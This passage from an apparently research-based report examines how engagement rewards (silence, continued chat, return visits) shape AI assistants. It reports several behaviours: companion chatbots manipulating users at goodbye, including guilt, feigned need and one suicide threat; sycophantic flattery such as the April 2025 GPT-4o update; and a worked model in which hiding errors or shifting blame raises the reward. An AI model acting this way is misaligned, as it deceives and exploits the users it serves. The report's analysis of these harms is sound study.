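None of these studies rewarded an assistant when users ended the chat or didn't follow up. A limited search of the literature found no experiment that did so and then measured whether the answers became more or less accurate. Companies may have run such tests privately, since they have the necessary logs. For now, the argument that these rewards favour answers that sound confident and final over accurate ones rests on studies of how people react to answers and on the results of training with related rewards.

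Several academic studies address related questions but don't answer this one. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on data in which most replies have no recorded reaction, similar to what a developer with mostly silent users would have. They made this data from public collections of rated replies by hiding many of the positive ratings, to imitate people who are satisfied but do nothing. This let them check their reward models against the original ratings, but the silence was simulated, and rating a reply's quality doesn't verify its facts.

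Other researchers trained models on users' follow-up messages. Liu and colleagues found that adding the content of users' feedback, such as a request for clarification, improved a model on MTBench, a set of short test questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions. With the method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a follow-up message unrelated to the previous answer produces almost no training signal. These results show how noisy the logs are. Since even written feedback gives mixed results, there is little reason to expect silence to be an easy signal to learn from. The results don't show what an assistant would learn from silence.

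The closest commercial case is Intercom's support agent Fin, because Intercom counts silent exits as resolutions. In March 2026, VentureBeat reported that Intercom had trained Fin's model, Apex 1.0, with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes". The model resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 69.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and made up information 65% less often. If the reward included silent exits, this would be a case where training on them coincided with better accuracy.

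Neither the article nor the company has said whether training counted a customer's silence as success. According to the article, the training also taught the model to distinguish a resolved issue from a customer who is still frustrated, so silence may not have counted as success on its own. Fin's answers draw on the help pages of each business that uses it, which gives the model a source of accuracy independent of customers' reactions.

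According to Fin's website, Apex 2.0 has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations, or invented statements. A resolution counts as confirmed only if the customer says the answer helped, so silent exits can't have inflated the resolution figure. But as with Apex 1.0, the gains can't be credited to the training data alone, because Apex 2.0 also started from a stronger base model and Intercom has not separated the two effects.

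Researchers could run the missing experiment with simulated users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes language models trained on real conversations to play the user's part. These models open the conversation, respond to the assistant and decide when to stop. A conversation with four user messages yields five training examples, and the fifth teaches the model to end the chat. A researcher could have such a model ask two copies of an assistant questions with known answers, rewarding one copy when the simulated user leaves and the other when its answer is correct. The researcher could then compare the copies' accuracy and how certain they sound.

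The result would depend on whether the simulated users were as easy to mislead as real people. Language models often know more than the people they imitate, and they can have different tastes, as the simulated participants of Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues did. If simulated users recognised most wrong answers and objected to them, a reward for silence would look much safer than it is. Before using simulated users, a researcher would have to measure how often real users notice errors in the same answers and adjust the simulation to match.

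## Does rewarding longer conversations avoid the problem?

If rewarding silence favours answers that discourage users from continuing, a developer could instead count an answer as a success when the user writes back. Makers of social chatbots, which people talk to for company or entertainment, published experiments with this kind of reward in 2023. Their systems were far weaker than today's, but the experiments compared several behavioural signals on the same chatbot, which few later studies have done.

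### Chai's reward for continuing

Chai Research runs an app in which users chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company labelled the chatbot's replies according to what users did next. One rule was

label = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, otherwise 0

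The researchers tried several values of K and found that 2 worked best. With K = 2, the last two replies in every conversation count as failures, even if the user left only because it was bedtime. Telling someone that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 would also count as a failure if that was all they wanted to know.

A second rule gave a reply a 1 unless the user pressed the app's button for requesting a different reply. A third rule gave a 1 only if the user continued the conversation and didn't press the button.

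The researchers trained a small reward model on each kind of label but left the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers compared the three reward models with the plain chatbot over thirty days, giving each version its own group of at least 10,000 new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
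|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points, so the other two methods are hard to tell apart, but retention was probably lower with this method than with either of them. Replies that get users to send another message evidently don't always make them want to come back.

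In other tests, conversation length increased by up to 70%. Factors unrelated to what the chatbot wrote also affected length. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

### Which replies each signal favours

Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked, but did not examine what the winning replies were like. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) examined this for BlenderBot, an experimental chatbot from Meta, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They labelled 3.1 million of its messages from real conversations in several ways. One label recorded only whether the user replied. Others recorded whether the user's reply was long, or whether it was at least five words long and positive or joyful in tone.

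For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier chose one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for traits such as unfriendliness. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons a version won minus the share it lost.

| How the reply was chosen | Lead over original | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
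|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable wording, no user signal | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User likely to reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User likely to write 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User likely to respond positively | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User likely to respond with joy | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

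Choosing replies that users were likely to answer made the chatbot more controversial, and crowdworkers rated it no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke people into responding. All the shares are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 replies per version. With so few replies, the rise in controversial ones from 17.0% to 24.5% could be due to chance, but only barely. The choice of signal did matter, because the gap between 24.5% and the 8.5% seen when replies were chosen to get joyful responses is much too large to be chance.

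Every signal also led to more requests for information, whereas Meta's later training on hearts made its chatbot ask fewer closing questions. But choosing the most probable wording had much the same effect, so users' behaviour may explain little of the increase. The researchers did not test the new versions on live users, so we don't know whether people would have talked for longer. They also did not check facts, and users can respond joyfully to pleasant falsehoods too.

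### Meta's later use of the signal

Meta has since used predictions of whether users will continue a conversation, but more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used its scores to help select training examples. The main reward came from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies.

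The researchers decided against using behavioural signals directly as a reward in reinforcement learning because a model could exploit them too easily. For example, users react at different rates in romantic role-play and in requests for images, so a reward model can predict their reactions from the type of conversation without evaluating the reply. It can also rely too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the chat.

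Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement in live tests, but version 12 reduced engagement per active user by 2.9%. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65%. Optimizing too hard for predicted engagement can therefore reduce actual engagement, even when engagement is the company's goal.

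The model also lost some knowledge and skill during training. Version 7 scored 79.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it started from, and its score on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 68.0% to 50.5%. A reward for continuing the conversation can't explain this on its own, since Meta trained version 7 before the public launch and mainly on annotators' preferences. The researchers detected the loss only because they also ran tests with known answers.

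### How companion apps answer a goodbye

If leaving counts as a failure, a user's goodbye is the last chance to prevent one. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the app and then say goodbye. They then classified the replies.

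Five of the apps sometimes used manipulation to try to keep the user from leaving, such as making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or role-playing grabbing their arm. These replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none.

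De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether this behaviour came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. The differences between the apps don't show which. Chai, which had published its method for making conversations longer, had the lowest rate of the five, but the company may have changed its system since 2023. Users write Character.ai's characters, so some of the clinginess there may come from a character's description.

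The researchers then tested such replies in an experiment with 1,161 adults, who each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the companion replied with a neutral farewell, participants stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other manipulative replies kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

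Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five replies, but enjoyment explained neither effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants wrote again after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Training that rewards longer conversations would score that message as a success.

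Some of these tactics may drive customers away. In another experiment, people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. For the hook, which had prolonged conversations the most, it was 43. These are stated intentions about a fictional app, but they suggest that the most effective delaying tactic may also be the one users resent least.

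People in long relationships with a companion may face stronger pressure. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into talking longer and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study is too small to show how common this is.

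Lawmakers have begun to restrict such replies. According to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), the laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, 2027. Both require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent companion chatbots from feigning distress or loneliness when a minor wants to end a conversation. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also covers excessive praise meant to prolong use, but it does not mention the rewards companies use in training.

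### When length is part of the value

A long conversation isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation. Someone who spends an hour talking to a fictional character may simply enjoy it. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) treats length as a reasonable sign of engagement in casual chat. For emotional support, it favours signs that users are expressing their feelings or recognising a problem.

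*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies a similar approach to a well-being chatbot. Its reward combines several user behaviours, including signs of therapeutic progress, so the reward does not depend only on keeping users. The paper warns that the same method would work equally well for a company that wanted only engagement.

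Even in social chat, a chatbot's false statements can be associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. But a reward model trained to predict continuation would learn the correlation whatever its cause, and could favour false claims of sentience.

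### Factual questions with the sign reversed

When someone asks a factual question, a long exchange may mean that the answer made them curious, or that they have asked three times and still don't have an answer. Search sessions have the same ambiguity, since people who were exploring and people who were struggling made almost the same number of queries.

The earlier model of a reward for silence shows what happens when the sign changes. An assistant that earns 1 point when the user writes back, and 0 when the user doesn't, has

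expected reward for continuing = f + (1 − q) × d × (1 − f − g)

The symbols and illustrative values are the same as before. Accuracy q is 0.8, and the error detection rate d is 0.2. Among users who notice no error, the share f who ask more is 0.3. Among users who do notice an error, the share g who leave silently is also 0.3.

| Change | Reward for silence | Reward for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.684 | 0.316 |
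| The assistant makes no errors (q = 1) | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Fewer satisfied users ask for more (f = 0.2) | 0.780 | 0.220 |
| More satisfied users ask for more (f = 0.4) | 0.588 | 0.412 |

Rewarding longer conversations also rewards errors, because a user who notices one is more likely to write back, as Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional system Theta suggested. The effect might weaken over a longer conversation, since people who keep seeing obvious errors may give up.

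The largest gain again comes from changing f, this time by raising it. An assistant could raise it by being interesting, but also by giving half an answer and offering the rest. In the Theta experiment, bare answers drew far more follow-ups than answers with an explanation and sources. A reward for continuing would therefore favour leaving out the explanation and sources, even though the sources were what helped people catch mistakes.

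Chai's combined label would remove part of this problem. If everyone who noticed an error asked for another reply, and every such request earned the assistant 0 points, noticed errors would no longer increase its reward. The expected reward would be f × (1 − (1 − q) × d), or 0.288 in the worked example, compared with 0.300 for an assistant that made no errors. Accuracy would again increase the reward slightly, but the assistant would still gain far more by leaving users with something to ask.

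Rewarding longer conversations replaces pressure to close a conversation with pressure to prolong it, but neither reward can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that the user believes. If an assistant says that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 instead of 1869, a user who believes it may close the app or ask who built the canal. A reward for ending conversations would count the first as a success, and a reward for prolonging them would count the second.

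## Is a user's return a better reward?

A user told by an assistant that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 may close the app, put the date in an essay, and learn from a teacher that it is wrong. By then, a no-follow-up signal will have counted the answer as a success. But the user may now trust the assistant less and open it less often, which would lower the return rate. A return signal can therefore reflect mistakes that users discover after the conversation, which no signal from the conversation can do.

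A reward for return also doesn't depend directly on conversation length, so an assistant gains nothing just by cutting users off or keeping them talking. At Chai, the reward that produced the longest conversations was not the one that brought the most users back. Bing chose sessions per user for a similar reason, believing that satisfied people come back more often.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) turns this reasoning into a model of how often people use a recommender system, software that picks videos, posts or products for them. In the model, users return sooner after an item whose usefulness to them is above a certain threshold, and later after one below it. If items keep falling below the threshold, the user eventually stops coming back. Heavy use also reduces interest, so keeping people on the system for as long as possible today can mean they use it less later. But the model infers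 usefulness from the user's own ratings, so a wrong answer that the user rated highly would bring them back sooner, just as a right one would.

### Training on something that happens next week

A developer can record silence within minutes, but has to wait a month to measure a monthly return rate. A company that updates its assistant every few hours, as Cursor does, would be training on reactions to a version it replaced weeks earlier.

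Return is also hard to credit to one answer. If someone asks 20 questions in a week and then stays away, there is no record of which answer, if any, was the reason. Recommender systems have the same problem. Users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou return or stay away after watching many videos, and the company could not divide the credit among them. Cai (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describes how Kuaishou instead used reinforcement learning, which can optimise an outcome that depends on a series of choices, to minimise the total time between a user's sessions.

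Cai reports that standard methods failed because users' return is uncertain, biased and long delayed. The adapted method raised retention in live experiments, and Kuaishou adopted it across the app. So return can work as a training reward, at least for a company with enormous amounts of data. The result doesn't show whether users were glad to open the app more often, and short videos, unlike an assistant's answers, are rarely right or wrong.

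*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a system called FeedRec, tested on 1,000 simulated users and 5,000 items. The researchers made how soon users returned depend on how varied the recommendations were. In one version the relationship was linear, and in another a moderate amount of variety brought users back soonest. FeedRec learned the pattern in both versions. A system trained on return will presumably learn whatever brings people back, whether that is accuracy or something else.

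Developers can avoid the delay by training on an earlier event that correlates with users returning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a large recommender system that uses revisits as training labels in this way, and Meta chose hearts partly because they are linked to retention. This makes training easier but gives up much of the advantage of waiting to see whether the user returns. A heart tapped seconds after an answer can't reflect a mistake the user discovers later, even if people who give hearts return more often.

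Not returning is also ambiguous. A tenant who needed one letter to a landlord may not need an assistant again for months, however good the letter was. In an A/B test, such users add noise without favouring either version, unless one version meets needs more permanently. An assistant that teaches people to fix their own spreadsheets could have a lower return rate than one that fixes each spreadsheet for them, because the people it taught no longer need its help.

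### Coming back and wanting to

People may also return out of habit, for comfort, or because they have nothing better. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

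Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and treats the thoughtful self's wishes as what the user really wants. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item, such as a post or a video, to the thoughtful self.
- W is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- c is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants another.
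- m is "moreishness", the chance that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one.

A visit has two phases. Until the thoughtful self has had enough, each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps going, and each item costs W. Adding up the average length of both phases gives

items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − c) + m ÷ (1 − m)

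net value of a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − c) − W × m ÷ (1 − m)

The thoughtful self chooses to visit only if the net value isn't negative. The table shows an example with v = 2 and c = 0.5 for two people, one of whom has slightly better alternatives to visiting.

| Moreishness (m) | Items per visit | Net value if W = 1 | Net value if W = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
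| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 (stops visiting) |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | −0.3 (stops visiting) | −1.2 (stops visiting) |

As moreishness rises, visits get longer but less valuable, until the user suddenly quits. A platform that measured only visit length would seem to be improving until then. Return is a better measure here because the number of visitors falls once visits become worthless, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking it alongside session length.

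But return is a coarse measure even in this model. The first person keeps visiting while the value of a visit drops by three-quarters. The second stops visiting sooner only because W is higher, so the return rate partly measures how good people's alternatives are.

The model also makes return look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that every visit begins with a considered decision. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out habit formation, which they say may play a major role in overconsumption. They also discuss content that reaches people inside other apps, where the thoughtful self has no chance to refuse it. Habits and prompts like these can keep bringing people back to something they would rather use less.

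The model also assumes that users can accurately estimate how much they gain from a visit, and this assumption matters more for an assistant. Someone who has received several wrong answers without noticing will overestimate the gain, so even their thoughtful self will choose to return.

### What engagement ranking chose

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting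 ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be angrier than a random recent one about 63% of the time. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side were each 0.24 standard deviations higher. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

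The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Instead, participants reported more of all four emotions. This shows that testing a system for retention doesn't guarantee that its users will feel better. It doesn't show which tweets a ranking trained on return would promote, because Twitter ranked tweets by immediate engagement.

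When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted to see, the selection was less angry, partisan and hostile. It may also have contained more views that participants already agreed with.

### Flattery and the intention to return

People's liking for agreement affects assistants too. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy makes people more willing to come back.

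In two experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 1,605 participants in total imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In a third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

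Afterwards, participants rated how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions on a seven-point scale. Agreeable replies raised this rating by 0.83 and 0.96 points in the first two experiments and by 0.61 points (13%) in the live chat. People also rated the agreeable replies as better and trusted the model more.

Advice that agreed with people was arguably worse for them. In the live chat, people who received agreement were about one point more convinced, on the same scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Rewarding users' return would still have favoured the assistant that agreed with them.

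The study's design limits what this result shows. The researchers asked participants whether they intended to return but did not observe whether they did. They also compared agreement only with disapproval, so the result may simply reflect people's dislike of being told that they are in the wrong. The flattering assistant's advantage might have been much smaller over a neutral one that presented both sides.

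In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels and in random order, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the flattering assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose the flattering assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to cite objective advice. In another study from the paper, people rated the flattering and neutral assistants about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

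Flattery can also make a matter feel settled. In a study of 592 people who discussed a personal situation with an assistant, those given a flattering assistant felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough than those given a neutral one, though the effect was small. The question was about a later conversation with a friend, partner or relative, not about further messages to the assistant. If people feel the same way about messaging the assistant, flattery could score well under both a reward for silence and a reward for return.

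Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal topics with one of the three assistants every other day, and the rest had no assistant. By the end, users of the flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, and they had come to feel increasingly understood by it. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). So the preference for flattery doesn't seem to wear off within three weeks.

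But participants came back on a set schedule, so the study couldn't measure whether they would have returned on their own. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on extended AI use, notes that controlled studies typically schedule the sessions and last only weeks. Field studies can follow natural use for longer, but can't establish what caused it.

People might eventually leave an assistant because it flatters them, but only if they recognise the flattery. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, believes users know that AI models flatter them (Stanford University, 2026). In the experiments, however, participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". People may know that assistants flatter in general but not suspect it when an assistant agrees with them.

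### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

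The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the model in small A/B tests. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the evaluation and A/B test results.

The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

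Seven months later, The New York Times reported that users' return had already been part of the case for releasing the faulty version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They write that by April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of the standout version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

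The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. The company released it anyway, and vocal users immediately complained about the flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Public ridicule exposed the problem within days, whereas the return figures had been favorable.

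These accounts describe two uses of user behaviour. OpenAI used ratings as a reward in training, so they directly shaped the model's responses. Data on whether users returned helped the company choose between finished versions. Neither OpenAI's explanations nor the Times report says that OpenAI trained the model to make people return, so the case can't show what such training would produce.

Choosing a version by its return rate still favours whatever brings people back, but less strongly than training on return rate does. If five versions differ at random, the best will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Training can go much further because it repeatedly adjusts the model in the rewarded direction. But a company that picks the winner at every update and builds the next set of versions from it also moves in that direction step by step.

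A defender of return as a reward could object that the tests were too short. People might have tired of HH after a month or two, but OpenAI rolled it back too soon for anyone to find out. However, some evidence suggests that flattery has lasting appeal. GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic, according to chief executive Sam Altman. When the company released the less validating GPT-5 in August, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

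In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and people who were already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, if return rate were used to measure satisfaction, these users would rank among the most satisfied.

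### What OpenAI says it measures

In August 2025, OpenAI said it cares more about whether people leave ChatGPT "having done what [they] came for" than about clicks or time spent. It said it also checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful enough to come back to. It added that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment.

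The first of these aims is much closer to what a developer should want than silence or return, but unlike those two, it isn't recorded in logs. The company doesn't explain in its statement how it would distinguish users who got what they came for from users who only think they did.

Later reports suggest that the number of people returning remained important. In November 2025, a spokesperson told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and repeated its reason for tracking whether users return. But in October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT had declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported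 that Altman was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research projects. A target for daily users gives staff a reason to prefer versions that people return to, although it is not itself a training reward.

### When return would punish a wrong answer

A wrong answer lowers the return rate only if the user discovers the error, blames the assistant for it and has somewhere else to go. The earlier model of a reward for silence can be adapted to show how much these conditions matter. Suppose that

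- R is the share of users who return if they have found no fault with the assistant.
- D is the share of wrong answers that the user discovers sooner or later.
- b is the share of discovered errors for which the user blames the assistant.
- s is the share of users who have a good alternative and will switch to it after such an error.
- n is the number of questions each user asks before the developer checks who has returned.

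With q again standing for accuracy, the chance that any one answer is wrong, discovered and held against the assistant is (1 − q) × D × b. A user gets through all n questions without such an error with probability (1 − (1 − q) × D × b)ⁿ. Therefore

return rate = R × [1 − s × (1 − (1 − (1 − q) × D × b)ⁿ)]

For illustration, take q = 0.8, R = 0.6, D = 0.4, b = 0.5, s = 0.2 and n = 20. D is twice the detection rate used earlier because users now have time to find out.

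| Change | Return rate |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3% |
| The assistant makes half as many errors (q = 0.9) | 56.0% |
| Users discover half as many errors (D = 0.2) | 56.0% |
| Users blame the assistant half as often (b = 0.25) | 56.0% |
| Half as many users have a good alternative (s = 0.1) | 56.7% |
| More of the users who find no fault return (R = 0.7) | 62.2% |

Accuracy raises the return rate, but hiding errors raises it just as much, and so does shifting the blame, for instance by suggesting that the user's question was unclear. As with silence, the largest gain in the table is unrelated to errors. Raising R from 0.60 to 0.63, whether by flattery, a pleasant tone or better service, would increase the reward as much as halving the error rate.

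The effects of errors build up over many answers, so whether users return is more useful for comparing versions than for judging single answers. To detect that a version makes half as many errors, a developer would need about 5,300 users in each group if each user asks 20 questions, but about 660,000 if each asks one. The signal is weak in training, where every answer needs its own score. A wrong answer in this example lowers the chance that the user returns by about one percentage point, while in the earlier example it lowered the chance of silence by eight points.

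The conditions hold much better in some settings than in others. A programmer whose code crashes can try a competing tool the same afternoon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (April 2026) relayed that OpenAI was struggling to keep subscribers and that Anthropic had gained ground in coding and business markets. This shows that customers have alternatives, but not that they left because of wrong answers.

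Developers can also make it harder for users to leave. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes a new default model that draws more on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. Users benefit from having to repeat themselves less, but a competitor's assistant would start without that history, so some may stay even after they catch a serious mistake.

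## How can the signal be corrected so that it favours accuracy?

A reward for silence favours accuracy only weakly, because users often don't notice errors. To make it favour accuracy more strongly, a developer needs information that silence doesn't contain. Some researchers look for that information in what users write, while others check the answers directly. They have tested several methods, mostly on public chat logs and simulated users, but none of the tests described here tried to correct an existing reward for silence.

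### Learning only from what users write

One remedy is to ignore silence, so that users who left without writing again don't appear in the data. Peng and colleagues did this when they built WildReward, a reward model based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Since most follow-up messages express no opinion of the previous answer, the researchers had a language model sort them into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. They dropped the messages that remained unclear, which left 186,000 examples.

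The researchers then compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, the kind that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers.

| Test | What the model has to do | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | Prefer a correct answer to a wrong one with a more appealing style | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE Correctness | Pick out correct answers | 65.6% | 64.4% |
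| JudgeBench | Prefer the correct answer to a difficult question | 66.0% | 70.2% |
| PPE Human | Agree with people's preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |

The results on RM-Bench Hard and PPE Correctness are the main evidence that user behaviour can favour accuracy. WildReward, with 8 billion parameters, beat conventional models with 70 billion on both tests. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because people complain about wordy answers that turn out to be wrong. But the lead on PPE Correctness is small, and WildReward trailed on JudgeBench, which also tests for correct answers.

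WildReward's performance may not be due entirely to user feedback either. It started from Qwen3, a newer model than those behind its rivals, and the researchers did not train Qwen3 on conventional preference pairs for comparison. Some of the labels also depend on the labelling model's opinion, because its instructions allowed it to judge the answer directly when the user's message was unclear. Others depend on inferences about the user, because the researchers relabelled about 12,310 neutral reactions as positive when the user had praised a similar exchange within two turns.

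Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train a small Llama model. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 83.6% to 87.9%, but its score on a broad knowledge test barely changed, from 48.0% to 48.9%. The largest gains were on tests in which an AI judge compares the style and substance of whole replies.

Written feedback also needs correcting, because users complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers had a language model look for such complaints and fixed 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrected labels, a smaller version of WildReward preferred a refusal for 90.4% of sensitive requests in tests, up from 28.5%. But it preferred a helpful answer for only 72.0% of harmless requests, down from 97.0%.

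This correction wouldn't protect an assistant that admits it doesn't know something. The instructions treat any refusal of a harmless question as a mistake, so a complaint about "I'm unable to answer that" would still count against the assistant.

### When feedback made answers worse

*Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from a million conversations. A model trained on them beat the original model in up to 78% of test cases. Liu and colleagues later re-examined this approach and got less encouraging results.

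The researchers started with conversations in which a user had reacted negatively, and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time. If complaints contain useful information, the models should have learned more from the second version.

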